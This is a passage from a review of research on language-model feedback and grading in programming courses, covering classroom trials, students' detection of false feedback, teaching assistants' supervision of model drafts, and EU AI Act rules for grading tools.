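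Human marks can also correct a consistent bias. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had 12 models grade 2,377 school essays at least three times each. Repeating the grading made the marks more stable but no closer to human accuracy. The strictest and most lenient models differed by an average of 219 points on a 1,000-point scale, although all 12 had similar correlations with the human marks. Comparing a model's marks with human marks on 30 to 100 essays was enough to correct most of the error that an adjustment could remove. In the worst case, the share of false fails at a cut-off mark dropped from 56% to 10%. The adjustment could not fix disagreements about individual essays.

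Such a correction may stop working when the provider updates the model. Sunkavalli compared five pairs of older and newer models, and the average mark shifted in every pair, by up to 133 points. One model also became unavailable during the study. Regrading the same 20 essays with the old and new versions revealed four of the five shifts. A programming course could keep 20 marked submissions and regrade them whenever the model changes.

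## Trials of model feedback with students

Experts rate feedback on whether it is true and clear, but flawed feedback can still help a student. For example, a model might tell the student who wrote `largest` that the `return` line is at fault but give a muddled reason. An expert would mark the explanation wrong, yet the student might look at the line and notice the indentation error. Another student might believe the explanation and rewrite the comparison. A live trial, in which only some students get the feedback, can measure whether it helps overall.

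Whether feedback saves students time on average depends on how often messages are wrong and how much time a wrong message wastes. If a correct message saves a student two minutes, a wrong one wastes six, and a share *q* of messages is wrong, the average saving is 2(1 − *q*) − 6*q*, or 2 − 8*q* minutes per message. Feedback then saves time on average if fewer than a quarter of the messages are wrong, although some students still lose time.

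In the programming trials below that measured repairs, students got model feedback only after a program failed to compile or failed a test. This prevents most false alarms on correct programs, the most common mistake in the experiments with planted bugs. The results are therefore weak evidence about a tool that comments on every submission.

### Faster repairs in a web development course

*The Effects of Structured LLM-Generated Feedback on Programming Assignment Performance* reports a two-month trial in an online web development course. Students whose submissions failed always saw the error logs from the automated tests. Some also saw a message from GPT-4o, an outdated model, whose prompt included a sample solution. The platform randomly picked the type of message for each student and assignment. General feedback listed up to three problems with a fix for each, single-issue feedback gave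 one problem and its fix, and diagnostic feedback described up to three problems without giving fixes.

The researchers analysed 3,153 student-assignment pairs, 1,228 of them without model feedback. They modelled the logarithm of the time between a student's first submission and first correct one. A coefficient of *b* multiplies this time by *e*ᵇ, so −0.214 multiplies it by 0.81, a 19% reduction.

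| Feedback | Coefficient | Time saved | 95% interval | Fewer attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-issue | −0.214 | 19% | 9% to 28% | 9% |
| Diagnostic | −0.194 | 18% | 7% to 27% | 18% |
| General | −0.122 | 11% | 0% to 22% | 16% |

A repair that would take five minutes with the error logs alone takes about four with single-issue feedback. The intervals overlap so much that the trial doesn't show which format is fastest. The comparison with no feedback is less reliable than the comparison between formats, because random assignment covered only part of the class. The group without feedback had 206 students, and about 160 students received each type of message.

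Students eventually solved 98.1% of assignments without the feedback, so there was almost no room to improve completion. With it, they solved 98.5% to 99.2%. The trial measured how quickly students repaired a program, which does not show whether they learned, because a message that gives away the answer also saves time.

The analysis of speed covers only assignments that students solved within 30 minutes. This limit could have hidden harm if bad messages had misled students for hours. However, it excluded 5.8% of the solved assignments without feedback and between 4.9% and 5.6% of those with it, so it probably doesn't explain the time saved.

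The messages worked less well on material newer than the model. One part of the course taught technology released after GPT-4o's training data ended, and another taught older technology. The published coefficients imply these savings in time:

| Feedback | Older material | Newer material |
|---|---|---|
| Single-issue | 31% | 9% |
| Diagnostic | 16% | 19% |
| General | 21% | 5% |

On the newer material, only diagnostic feedback produced a statistically significant saving. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o could still identify what was wrong but sometimes proposed a fix for an older version of the technology. This fits the table, because diagnostic feedback is the only type that leaves out the fix. But the newer material covered code that runs in the browser, while the older material covered code that runs on a server, so the topic may also explain some of the difference.

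Students could vote on each message, and the 31 they rated poor show what false feedback looks like in practice. Besides the 12 mentioned earlier, which criticised code written like the course's own examples, 12 proposed fixes for an outdated version. Seven found nothing wrong although the tests were failing, and four named a false problem while missing the real one. Three were correct, and the students later applied them. (Some messages fall into more than one group.)

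The median student needed 7.5 attempts and about 17 minutes on assignments with a message rated poor, compared with three attempts and under three minutes on those with a message rated good. Bad feedback did not necessarily cause this gap. Students usually voted "poor" only after several failed submissions, so the votes may reflect a hard assignment or a bad mood. Students also cast only 45 votes, roughly one for every hundred messages.

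### Mixed results with newer models

Many of the same researchers went on to study three newer models in a live web development course. Mihaylova, Hellas and colleagues (2026), in *It's Complicated*, compared single-issue and diagnostic feedback with the platform's ordinary test results:

| Outcome | o3-mini, autumn 2025 | GPT-5-mini, spring 2026 | GPT-5.5, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next submission correct | More often with both | More often with single-issue | More often with diagnostic |
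| Attempts to solve | Fewer with both | Fewer with both | Unclear |
| Time to solve | Shorter with both | Longer with diagnostic | Shorter with single-issue |
| Ever solved | No clear difference | No clear difference | No clear difference |

Where the table names only one format, the result for the other was unclear. The table can't be used to rank the models because the students and prompts changed along with the model, and from January 2026 students got feedback only if they opted in. The GPT-5.5 column is also based on only 227 first failed attempts that received feedback. It seems that feedback often reduced the number of attempts, while its effect on time varied.

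Longer messages were associated with worse results. For every additional 205 characters, the odds that the next submission was correct fell by about half, and students needed about 21% more attempts to finish. This may be because shorter messages are easier to use, but also because difficult faults need longer explanations. Mihaylova and colleagues accounted for differences between students and between exercises, but not for how bad each program was. They propose an experiment on message length to test these explanations.

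They also looked at steps of the final project that students completed without direct feedback from the model. In the GPT-5-mini period, students who had received feedback earlier in the same part of the course solved 95.6% of these steps, compared with 98.1% for the others. Students may have come to depend on the feedback, or weaker students may have been more likely to receive it. The data give some support to the second explanation, because students who later received feedback already needed more attempts on project steps they had begun before their first message.

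### Hints and generated tests in a Python course

*A Classroom Study of LLM-Generated Feedback Intervention in Introductory Programming* compares hints with test cases in a Python course at an American university in autumn 2025. In the weekly labs, a student whose program failed received a short hint explaining the fault, a test case meant to expose it, or only the verdicts of the instructor's tests. GPT-4o mini wrote the hints and the test cases. Students were randomly assigned to groups within each lab and changed groups between labs. The dataset covers 215 students and 6,693 submissions.

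Neither kind of feedback had a visible effect on the next submission. The share of tests passed rose by only 2 or 3 percentage points on average in every group, and about a third of resubmissions improved on the previous submission.

Among problems that students got wrong at first, the odds of eventually reaching a correct solution were 2.33 times as high with hints as without AI feedback. If 80% would have succeeded without AI feedback, for example, that odds ratio would raise the share to about 90%. The paper's description of students with hints as "more than twice as likely" to succeed treats odds as probabilities. These students were also about 9% more likely to succeed at any given attempt.

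The association between receiving generated tests and eventual success was too small to distinguish from zero, and students who received the tests were, if anything, slightly slower to reach a correct solution.

Bad tests are one likely reason. As described earlier, only 66% of the tests correctly exposed the student's fault, and the reference solution also failed another 24%. A student who trusts a test that requires `largest([3, 8, 5])` to return 5 will try to make the program return the wrong answer. Submissions that received invalid tests had lower pass rates, though it may also be harder to write valid tests for badly flawed programs.

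Even valid tests did not go with fewer later submissions. The researchers suspect that beginners lack the debugging skills to use a counterexample.

The hints appear much more reliable than the tests, but the researchers checked them differently. Software ran each test against the student's program and a reference solution, while GPT-4.1 judged a sample of 442 hints and labelled 92.5% helpful, 5.4% vague and 2.0% incorrect. Model judges have been too generous in other studies, and GPT-4.1 may have shared some blind spots with GPT-4o mini, which comes from the same company. An instructor might have found well over 2% of the hints incorrect. The better outcomes with hints don't depend on GPT-4.1's judgments, since they were measured from the students' own submissions.

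The researchers call their results associations, not effects, because feedback appeared only after a failure. In *A Risk-Adaptive and Evidence-Constrained Framework for Generative AI Feedback in Programming Education*, Wang (2026) reanalysed the randomised part of the same data, which covered 552 failed submissions from 124 students. After a hint, the odds that a student's next two attempts would both fail were 0.23 times those without AI feedback (95% interval 0.09 to 0.60). For generated tests, the odds ratio was 1.20, with an interval from 0.64 to 2.26, which is compatible with either benefit or harm. It is reassuring that the two analyses agree, but the second doesn't replicate the first because both use the same students.

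Students had mixed opinions of the feedback. In Wang's exit survey, 19 of 37 respondents rated its helpfulness 4 or 5 out of 5. When asked how much they had learned from it, 14 chose 4 or 5 and 11 chose 1 or 2.

### Performance without the model

To find out whether students have learned from feedback, researchers have to test them again without it. Few studies of feedback on programs have done this, and most of those few dealt with compiler errors, which are easier to explain than logic errors.

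*Navigating Compiler Errors with AI Assistance* (Pankiewicz and Baker, 2024) describes an early trial in a Polish C# course for beginners. Students got GPT-4 hints for the first half of the problems in each module and none for the second half, while a control group never had hints. While the hints were available, the results were mixed, and for several common errors the control group did slightly better. Once the hints stopped, the students who had used them made fewer errors than the control group for five of the six most common error types. The exception was errors in converting between data types, which take more understanding to fix than a missing semicolon.

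This evidence is encouraging but weak. Because the platform was optional, only 61 of the 97 beginners submitted any work. The researchers also compared the error rates on charts without testing whether the differences could be due to chance.

Two other trials by the same researchers had less favourable results. Chen and colleagues describe one with 248 students, some of whom received GPT-4o feedback on compiler errors. These students finished a later test without the feedback in 27 minutes, compared with 33 for the control group, but scored no higher. Mihaylova and colleagues describe a 2023 experiment in which students who had practised with GPT hints were at first less successful on eight tasks without hints, although they solved the tasks faster. The gap in success shrank as students made more attempts.

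Mihaylova and colleagues also cite two null results. In a randomised comparison with 33 students, learning gains were similar with an AI tutor that could see the student's work, a general chatbot and no AI. With so few students, only a very large difference would have been detectable. In the other study, 69 learners aged 10 to 17 wrote code better while they had an AI code generator, but their overall scores on tests without it did not differ significantly, either immediately or a week later.

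*Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) reports the same pattern outside programming, in a trial that gave 153 students learning to write proofs access to AI feedback on homework either earlier or later in the course. Earlier access raised homework scores by 2.56 points (95% interval 0.17 to 4.94), but the researchers detected no gain on the next exam. With about 75 students in each group, a simple comparison would often miss an effect smaller than 0.45 standard deviations, so a modest gain remains possible.

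Access to a model can also change who takes the exam. *The GPT Surprise* (2024) describes an online coding class of 5,831 students in which researchers offered some students a chat interface with GPT-4. They estimate that students who used it did better on the exam. But the offer reduced exam participation on average, even though participation rose among students from less developed countries. Exam scores alone would not have shown the overall drop.

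The largest positive result comes from Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*. The trial covered 7,200 students in 55 classes on subjects such as statistics, machine learning and data analysis. Instructors designed their own AI tools, and the trial randomly assigned classes to use them immediately or a term later. The tools raised scores on exams taken without AI by 0.32 standard deviations (95% interval 0.06 to 0.59), enough to move an average student to about the 63rd percentile. Engagement and satisfaction did not change detectably.

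The tools ranged from practice tutors to simulated business meetings, so the result doesn't isolate the effect of feedback, or of feedback on code in particular. The researchers attribute the result to the instructors' involvement, but no class in the trial received a generic chatbot for comparison.

How students use a model may matter more than whether they have one. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) had 211 undergraduates study a technical topic and write an essay, with or without AI. Those with access scored 7.2 percentage points higher on an immediate test without AI and 3.9 points higher a week later. The gains lasted for students who used AI as a tutor and faded for those who had it write for them, though students chose how to use it. The paper also cites a 2026 study by Shen and Tamkin in which developers who learned a programming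 library with AI did substantially worse on a later test without it. Feedback that contains a finished solution invites students to let AI do the work, as the students whose gains faded did.

### Whether students notice false feedback

False feedback does less damage if students recognise that it is false. Ballestero-Ribó and Ortiz Martínez (2025), in *Prompt-Based Cost-Effective Evaluation and Operation of ChatGPT*, asked 11 first-year students to judge GPT-4 Turbo's feedback on four Python programs. The students knew that a program might be correct, and they had unlimited time.

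| Program | Feedback | Students who believed it | Their usefulness rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Correct | 11 of 11 | 4.4 out of 5 |
| Faulty | Correct but incomplete | 5 of 10 | 3.0 |
| Faulty | Wrong | 3 of 9 | 4.0 |
| Correct | Reported nonexistent errors | 6 of 10 | 3.7 |

Altogether, students believed true feedback in 16 of 21 cases and false feedback in 9 of 19. On one program they rejected true feedback half the time, so a general warning to distrust the model could make them ignore good advice. Those who believed the false reports rated them more useful than the correct but incomplete feedback, which is a reason not to rely on satisfaction surveys. The sample is tiny and the model old, but better models don't by themselves make students better at checking feedback.

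Students who judged the feedback correctly had often run the code to check it. Others trusted a message because it seemed "perfect", or distrusted one because it was confusing or contained no code.

In a larger study, which didn't involve programs, learners detected errors even less often. *Can Learners Navigate Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots?* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2025) studied people learning a STEM subject online with a chatbot that sometimes made factual errors. Most participants struggled to detect the errors, even with reading materials and internet access. Learners had about a 15% chance of reporting an error, according to the Stevens Institute of Technology's Stevens News. Those who encountered errors got 25% to 30% of the practice problems right, compared with 60% to 66% for a group whose chatbot made none.

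A follow-up by Li, Song and colleagues (2026), *Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots*, lists overtrust, mental overload and a preference for short-term gains as reasons learners miss errors. A beginner struggling with a loop has little attention left to check an explanation of it.

Students cope better with a model's mistakes when something other than the model reveals them. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (Pădurean, Mahapatra and colleagues, 2026), 917 students in a C course wrote prompts for a model that generated code. When the code was correct, the software usually replaced it with a version with a planted bug. The instructions warned students that the model was likely to make mistakes, and failing tests showed them when it had. After a planted bug, students were more likely to edit the code themselves, and to succeed on their next attempt, than after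 a failure caused by their own prompt.

These students only had to repair an error, because the failing test had already revealed it. A written hint usually comes with no such check. If a model tells the student who wrote the correct `largest` that the loop misses the last value, the student can refute the claim by running `largest([3, 5, 8])`, but only if they think to try it.

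## Trials of human supervision

Students often believe a model's false feedback, but an instructor or TA knows the material better and should catch more of the mistakes. Hoq and colleagues assumed this when they wrote that language models require expert supervision. Staff who check a model's output improve on the model alone only if they catch its mistakes without changing too many of its correct answers to wrong ones.

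Courses have tried three arrangements. In the first, staff approve or edit the model's draft before students see it. In the second, staff judge the work themselves and then look at the model's assessment. In the third, the model answers students directly, and staff step in only when a student asks for a person.

### Anchoring and over-reliance

Anchoring is the tendency of a person's estimate to shift toward the first number they see. A TA who would give the faulty `largest` 8 out of 10 when marking alone may give it 6 after seeing a proposed mark of 4, even if they read the code carefully. Over-reliance is accepting a wrong suggestion instead of working out the answer, and under-reliance is rejecting a correct one.

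A wrong suggestion is harder to reject when it comes with a convincing reason. For example, the correct version of `largest` replaces the stored number only when it finds a larger one. If the model proposes 6 out of 10 without giving a reason, the TA has to look for the fault and won't find one. But if the model adds that `>` skips values equal to the current best and should be `>=`, the TA can confirm that the comparison skips equal values and may accept the complaint. To reject it, the TA must also see that skipping them doesn't matter, because for `[8, 8, 3]` the function returns 8 whichever copy it stores.

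In *AI Knows Best?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) measured the effect of such reasons on 47 trained tutors and 48 people from an online recruitment site. Participants read tutors' replies to students and decided whether each was effective praise. In one round they saw only the replies. In the others they also saw GPT-4's verdicts, with or without a written reason and highlighted phrases. The researchers chose the items so that GPT-4 was wrong about 4 of the 20 in each round.

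On the items GPT-4 got wrong, the tutors made the same mistake 51.6% of the time without seeing its verdict, 66.0% with the bare verdict, and 75.0% with a written reason as well. Highlighted phrases without a reason made almost no difference compared with the bare verdict (65.4%). Tutors spent about 10 seconds on each item with a written reason, compared with 6 seconds for a bare verdict.

The people recruited online followed GPT-4's wrong verdicts more often than the tutors did, yet they were more accurate across all the rounds (74.7% against 71.2%). Expertise gave the tutors some protection against over-reliance, but it also led them to overrule GPT-4 more often when it was right, which lowered their accuracy.

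These figures may not apply directly to programs, because a TA can settle a doubt about a program by running it, which isn't possible with a sentence of praise. The researchers also made sure that the first five verdicts participants saw were right, which may have made the participants more trusting.

*Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026) reports a similar problem outside teaching, on 122 low-confidence items, most of which the AI got wrong. Participants adopted the AI's suggestion 77.0% of the time when it was right and 61.0% when it was wrong. The help raised their accuracy by 17.4 percentage points on the items the AI had right, but had no clear effect on the rest. A course that saves staff time by having them review only uncertain marks will give them items like these.

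### How many errors a check leaves

Let *e* be the share of the model's marks that are wrong, *c* the share of those errors that a checker corrects, and *a* the share of correct marks that the checker changes to wrong ones. After the check, the share of wrong marks is

*e*(1 − *c*) + (1 − *e*)*a*.

Suppose a TA checks a model's marks for 400 programs, corrects 60% of the wrong ones and spoils 5% of the correct ones. The result depends on how good the model was to begin with:

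| Wrong marks before the check | Errors the TA misses | Errors the TA adds | Wrong marks after the check |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 32 | 16 | 48 |
| 40 | 16 | 18 | 34 |
| 20 | 8 | 19 | 27 |

The same TA removes 40% of the weakest model's errors but makes the strongest model's marks worse. A check reduces errors only if *e* is greater than *a*/(*a* + *c*), which is about 7.7% here. As models improve, checkers must overrule them more carefully to avoid adding errors.

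The experiment by Chen and colleagues allows the same calculation with real people. Their published rates imply these numbers of mistakes by tutors per 100 items:

| What the tutors saw | Mistakes on the 20 items GPT-4 got wrong | Mistakes on the 80 items GPT-4 got right | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| No verdict | 10.3 | 20.1 | 30.4 |
| Bare verdict | 13.2 | 16.5 | 29.7 |
| Verdict and written reason | 15.0 | 12.4 | 27.4 |
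| GPT-4 alone | 20.0 | 0.0 | 20.0 |

When the tutors saw only GPT-4's verdict, they corrected 34% of its errors but changed about 21% of its correct answers to wrong ones. At those rates, their review would have reduced errors only if GPT-4 had been wrong on more than 38% of the items. Seeing written reasons as well made the tutors follow GPT-4 more often, whether it was right or wrong. They made slightly fewer mistakes overall because GPT-4 was usually right, but the difference in accuracy was too small to distinguish from chance.

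The tutors also tended to misjudge the same items as GPT-4. Without seeing its verdicts, they were wrong on 52% of the items it got wrong but on only 25% of the others. This overlap makes supervision less effective than it would be if their mistakes were independent. For example, if a model and a TA each misjudge 10% of programs, both will be wrong about only 1% if their mistakes are independent, but about more if they tend to misjudge the same programs.

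### Approving or editing a draft

*Feasibility Study of Augmenting Teaching Assistants with AI for CS1 Programming Feedback* (Ahmed, Sahai and colleagues, 2025) tested having teaching assistants (TAs) review AI-drafted feedback during a graded lab at IIT Kanpur, a large public university in India. The 185 students, from an introductory C course, had three hours to answer two questions on pointers and linked lists. A student whose program failed a test could ask for help. On the easier question, GPT-4 Turbo replied directly. On the harder one, a TA replied, either alone or with a draft from GPT-4 Turbo that the TA could approve, edit, delete or add to.

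The researchers checked GPT-4 Turbo's responses to all 115 requests it handled and found hallucinations in 8.7% of them. The TAs who had drafts added their own comments to about 83% of the responses, but they never deleted any of the model's text, and only one edited it. Ahmed and colleagues conclude that some TAs relied too much on the drafts and let inaccuracies through.

The added comments suggest that the TAs read the drafts rather than just approving them. They seem to have looked more for omissions than for errors. But an added comment leaves a false statement in place, so the student has to decide which part of the reply to believe. Students were bad at this, rating hallucinated feedback as highly as correct feedback, according to *Codaveri AI-Assisted Feedback*, a summary by AICET, the research team's own centre.

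There is too little evidence to support AICET's claim that the TAs' complacency was "pervasive". The TAs with drafts answered only 22 requests. At a hallucination rate of 8.7%, about two of those drafts would have contained a hallucination, and even a TA who catches half of all hallucinations would miss both a quarter of the time.

Reviewed drafts did not improve students' performance. Between 36% and 40% of students who asked for help with the harder question solved it, whether or not their TA had drafts, and scores did not differ significantly. Students whose TAs had ordinary drafts needed significantly more attempts than students whose TAs worked alone, although this compares 5 students with 13.

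The length of the model's feedback may explain the extra attempts. It averaged 129 words per program and tended to cover every mistake, while TAs working alone wrote about 13 words on the next step. Some of these TAs also gave the answer away, so their students may have needed fewer attempts without learning more. Experts, who judged the feedback itself, considered the replies based on ordinary drafts more accurate and helpful than those from TAs working alone. Two of the TAs assigned to work alone may have used ChatGPT, since some of their replies were unusually long and grammatically flawless.

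The drafts did not save time either. TAs given Socratic drafts, which ask the student a question instead of naming the fault, took significantly longer to reply than TAs given no draft. Such a draft might ask what to check before removing an element from a stack. To approve that question, the TA must work out which fault it refers to and then decide whether the program has it.

Tools that propose marks have saved more time. *Design and Evaluation of an AI-Assisted Grading Tool for Introductory Programming Assignments* (Nagakalyani, Chaudhary and colleagues, 2025) describes TA Buddy, a version of Code Llama fine-tuned on graded programs. It suggests a rating for each rubric criterion, which the teaching assistant accepts or overrules. Grading with TA Buddy took 24% less time than grading by hand, and the two methods produced grades that agreed 90% of the time.

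That agreement doesn't show that the assisted grades were accurate. Where the grades differed, the tool may have helped a TA notice a fault or led the TA to make a mistake. The 90% is also hard to interpret without knowing how often two TAs grading by hand would have agreed, and in some courses TAs don't agree often. Over-reliance could account for part of the time saved, because accepting a rating is quicker than checking it.

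*Fighting Fire with Fire* (2026) reports a larger time saving in an introductory course with 166 students and four TAs. A tool that used a language model cut grading time by 48% for handwritten exams and 25% for quizzes, compared with the grading platform Gradescope. Accepted requests for regrading rose from 0.1% to 0.5%. The paper calls this increase negligible, but the rate, though low, rose fivefold.

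Regrade requests also reveal only some of the errors, because students have no reason to report points they gained by mistake, and those who trust the grader may not check at all. The TAs liked the tool but worried that it skewed their perceptions of students, a risk that neither grading time nor complaints would reveal.

### Judging first

Mahinpei, Druchyna and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *When LLMs Help*, found a reason to withhold a model's grades from TAs until they have done their own grading. In a proof-based computer science course, they compared o3-mini's grades with those of TAs on 30 answers to a five-part problem. A graduate TA and an undergraduate TA chose the same rubric level for solution quality 87% of the time. The model's choice matched the graduate TAs' 67% of the time and the undergraduates' 63%. On the last part, the TAs agreed with each other on 93% of answers, but the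 model's choice matched each of theirs on only 33%.

When the model and a TA disagreed, the model had often found a real mistake but penalised it more heavily. It also marked students down for skipping steps that the course did not require. When two TAs disagreed, it was often because one had missed an error. A model can therefore be useful for pointing out what to recheck, even if its marks are too harsh to use. The researchers recommend separating grading from writing feedback.

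Mahinpei, Dean and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance for Discretionary Work*, applied this idea in an upper-level machine learning course with 11 TAs and 88 participating students. The homework consisted of written answers, not programs. A TA graded each answer, clicked "Done Grading", and then saw either a feedback draft from o4-mini or a message that there was no draft. The study randomly assigned which answers came with drafts. The TAs could use, edit or ignore a draft, and did not have to give any written feedback.

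The drafts raised the share of answers that received feedback by 10.8 percentage points (95% interval 8.6 to 13.0). The paper's counts suggest an increase from about 22% to 32%. However, TAs spent about 10.6 seconds longer on the feedback stage for each answer with a draft, so the drafts did not save time. Over 1,410 answers, the extra time adds up to about four hours, or roughly 100 seconds for every additional answer that received feedback. This is a modest amount of extra time for feedback that students would otherwise not have had.

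The drafts also acted as a check on the TAs. For 3.9% of the answers with drafts, TAs reported that they would have given a lower grade after reading the draft. In an interview, one TA described several occasions when a draft caught an error that the TA had missed, which the TA then confirmed. But nobody independently checked whether the lower grades would have been right. Since o3-mini had graded proofs more harshly than the TAs, some of these changes of mind may reflect a model's strictness. Because the TAs graded before reading the drafts, the course could at least see their original judgments.

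Experts compared 105 pairs of feedback without knowing which feedback TAs had written with drafts. They preferred the feedback written with drafts in 65 pairs and the other feedback in 4. They found no hallucinations in either, but the researchers did not report how many errors the drafts contained before the TAs edited them. The TAs may have removed the errors, or there may have been few to remove.

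TAs used the drafts less as the semester went on. They used a draft in 60% and 78% of their feedback on the first two homeworks, but in only 34% on the last. One TA explained that they stopped reading the drafts towards the end just to get the grading done. Skipping the drafts does little harm here because the TA has already graded the answer, but where staff approve drafts, the quickest shortcut for a tired TA is to approve one unread.

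In another trial, reported in *AI-Mediated Feedback Improves Student Revisions*, Lu, Ju and colleagues (2026) gave a tool called FeedbackWriter to 11 TAs in an introductory economics course with 354 students. Students wrote two essays and revised each one after feedback. For every criterion in the rubric, GPT-4o highlighted the relevant sentences, judged whether the essay met the criterion and drafted a comment. The comment boxes stayed empty until the TA added something. The tool did not hide GPT-4o's judgments, but the TAs said in interviews that they habitually made up their own minds before consulting them.

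The TAs kept 88.7% of GPT-4o's judgments and overturned 11.3%. One expert judged 60 of the essays on 35 criteria each and disagreed with GPT-4o 15.4% of the time. If the expert was right and the same rate held for all the essays, the TAs caught at most 73% of the errors, even if every change they made was a correction, and left at least four wrong judgments in every hundred. This is a rough estimate from one expert's reading, but none of the other classroom trials comes closer to measuring the share of errors that graders caught.

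TAs overturned 4.7 judgments per first draft on the first essay but only 0.7 on the second. Lu and colleagues attribute the drop to the second essay's clearer rubric. Different TAs used the tool for each essay, so the second group may also have been less critical.

The TAs found GPT-4o's overly strict judgments easier to correct than its overly lenient ones. When it wrongly marks a point as missing from an essay, the TA can look for the point and find it, but when it wrongly marks a criterion as met, nothing prompts the TA to look again. The same should be true of programs, since a TA can test a reported bug but has nothing to test when an error is missed. Supervision is therefore better suited to correcting false alarms than to finding missed errors.

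Students who received feedback through FeedbackWriter revised their essays more successfully than students whose TAs worked without it. The effect was 0.5 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 70th percentile. But the FeedbackWriter students did no better on a later test of the same material, and their TAs saved no time. The researchers scored the revisions with the same GPT-4o method that had produced the suggestions, which may have favoured students whose revisions matched how GPT-4o applied the rubric.

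Scores varied less between TAs when they used FeedbackWriter. The suggestions may have helped the TAs apply the rubric in the same way, or may have anchored them all to the same numbers, and the trial can't show which.

### Staff help on request

If staff can't check every hint, a course can let students decide which problems need human help. *Closing the Loop* (Phung, Brooks and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial of this approach in a four-week online course on Python for data science at the University of Michigan. The 82 students could request GPT-4o hints, which arrived in about 20 seconds. A student who rated a hint unhelpful could send the problem to an instructor anonymously, with a note about what was still unclear.

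Students received 673 hints and rated 146 of them (22%) unhelpful, but they sent only 16 (2.4% of all hints) to the instructor. They waited an average of 13.5 hours for a reply, mostly because the instructor was offline. Once the instructor opened a request, a reply took 17.8 minutes on average. Students kept working on their code while they waited, but they solved only 4 of the 16 problems before the reply came.

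This arrangement uses little staff time, but it depends on students to notice that something is wrong. If a student believes a false hint, the instructor never sees it. Even when students rejected a false hint, they often didn't ask for more help. The nine students who contacted the instructor at least once had rated 13 incorrect hints unhelpful, and they referred seven of them to the instructor. The long wait may have discouraged some students from asking.

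The instructor's replies were often flawed too. One of the researchers rated only seven of the 16 as high quality. The other nine were incorrect, uninformative, unclear or aimed at the wrong problem. Of the seven replies written in cases where the AI hint had been incorrect, six were not rated high quality.

Over-reliance is an unlikely explanation, because the instructor knew that the student had found the hint unhelpful. The problems were probably hard. Students forward a problem to the instructor only after the model has failed to help, so these 16 cases aren't typical of the instructor's work. They are consistent with Chen and colleagues' finding that the items that mislead models overlap with those that mislead people. The evidence comes from only one instructor and one rater, but it suggests that a course can't assume a person will succeed where the model fails.

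### Accuracy of the final marks

None of these classroom trials measured whether the final marks were right. Nagakalyani and colleagues measured how well two ways of grading agreed, and *Fighting Fire with Fire* counted regrade requests. Mahinpei and colleagues had TAs grade before the drafts appeared, so their trial tested only the feedback. The other trials measured the quality of feedback or how students did afterwards. The simulation of selective review described earlier estimated the accuracy of final marks, but its reviewers never saw the model's suggestions.

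Most of the trials also compared staff who had a model's help with staff who didn't, which measures the effect of giving TAs a model. To measure the effect of having people check a model's output, a trial must include a group of students who get that output unchecked. Ahmed and colleagues had such a group only on the easier question, where no TA reviewed the drafts. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that they had none and recommend including one in future work.

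Evidence about learning is equally limited. Lu and colleagues found no difference on a later test, and Phung and colleagues did not measure learning. No trial followed the same staff for more than a semester, so nobody knows how carefully TAs would check drafts after a year of seeing mostly correct ones.

The models in these trials are now outdated, and newer ones probably make fewer mistakes, which should leave fewer for staff to miss. But the remaining mistakes could be harder to catch, because a TA who has approved 50 correct drafts in a row may not read the next one closely. Lu and colleagues point to decades of automation research, which found that people who monitor an automatic system can lose track of what it is doing and then struggle to take over when it fails.

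Rarer errors also make supervision harder to study. Researchers need roughly 100 errors to estimate the share that staff catch to within about ten percentage points. If 2% of drafts contain an error, staff would have to review about 5,000 drafts to encounter that many. Researchers could instead plant errors in drafts, as they already do in programs, and correct any that staff miss before students see the drafts. They could then compare the final marks with reference marks from graders who have not seen the model's suggestions.

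## Rules and working arrangements for classrooms

Regulators in the European Union and England rely on human supervision to make AI marking safe, even though staff in classroom trials let some of the models' mistakes through. The regulators' rules are much stricter for marks than for feedback.

### When a grading tool is high-risk in the EU

The EU's AI Act regulates AI systems mainly by their use. The Act's current annex of high-risk uses, reproduced in Eduverse's *Classification of high-risk AI systems*, includes systems "intended to be used to evaluate learning outcomes". High-risk systems are legal, but the Act places duties on both the provider that supplies the system and the deployer that uses it, such as a university.

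Those duties do not apply yet. A law called the Digital Omnibus on AI postponed them in July 2026, and the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 as the starting date. Systems already in use by then are mostly exempt until their design changes significantly. However, datalawgy notes in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems* that those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

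The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) separate summative evaluation, which leads to a grade or qualification, from formative evaluation, which helps a student improve. Only systems that contribute to summative evaluation are high-risk. A tool that tells a student the `return` in `largest` is inside the loop would therefore not be high-risk, but one that proposes 8 out of 10 for the same program would be if the homework counts towards the final grade. This applies even if a TA approves the mark, because human involvement doesn't affect the classification, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard explains.

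A tool can also become high-risk because of how a teacher uses its output. The European Commission's *Education and vocational training* includes the example of a learning assistant that gives students feedback and writes a report with grades after each unit. It counts as high-risk because the teacher uses the reports to help decide final grades. Programs that only average existing grades, or that flag unusual patterns in an instructor's marking for a person to investigate, can fall outside the category.

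The guidelines are not binding. The Commission planned to adopt the final version by the end of 2026, according to the newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded. The draft leaves out adaptive learning systems, but the Act also covers evaluations that "steer the learning process", which seems to describe a tutor that chooses the next exercise from a student's results. A court could therefore read the Act more strictly.

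### What the Act asks of the person in charge

Article 14 of the Act, on human oversight, requires the provider to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, notice when it malfunctions and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to ignore or reverse a result, stop the system, and stay aware of automation bias, the Act's term for over-reliance.

Article 26 requires a university, as the deployer, to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The university must also monitor the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell students that it is using the system to help decide their marks. A student TA who can't change a mark without asking the lecturer probably lacks the necessary authority.

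A university that builds its own grader on a general chatbot may count as a provider as well as a deployer, and would then have both sets of duties. This could affect many tools that instructors have built for their own courses.

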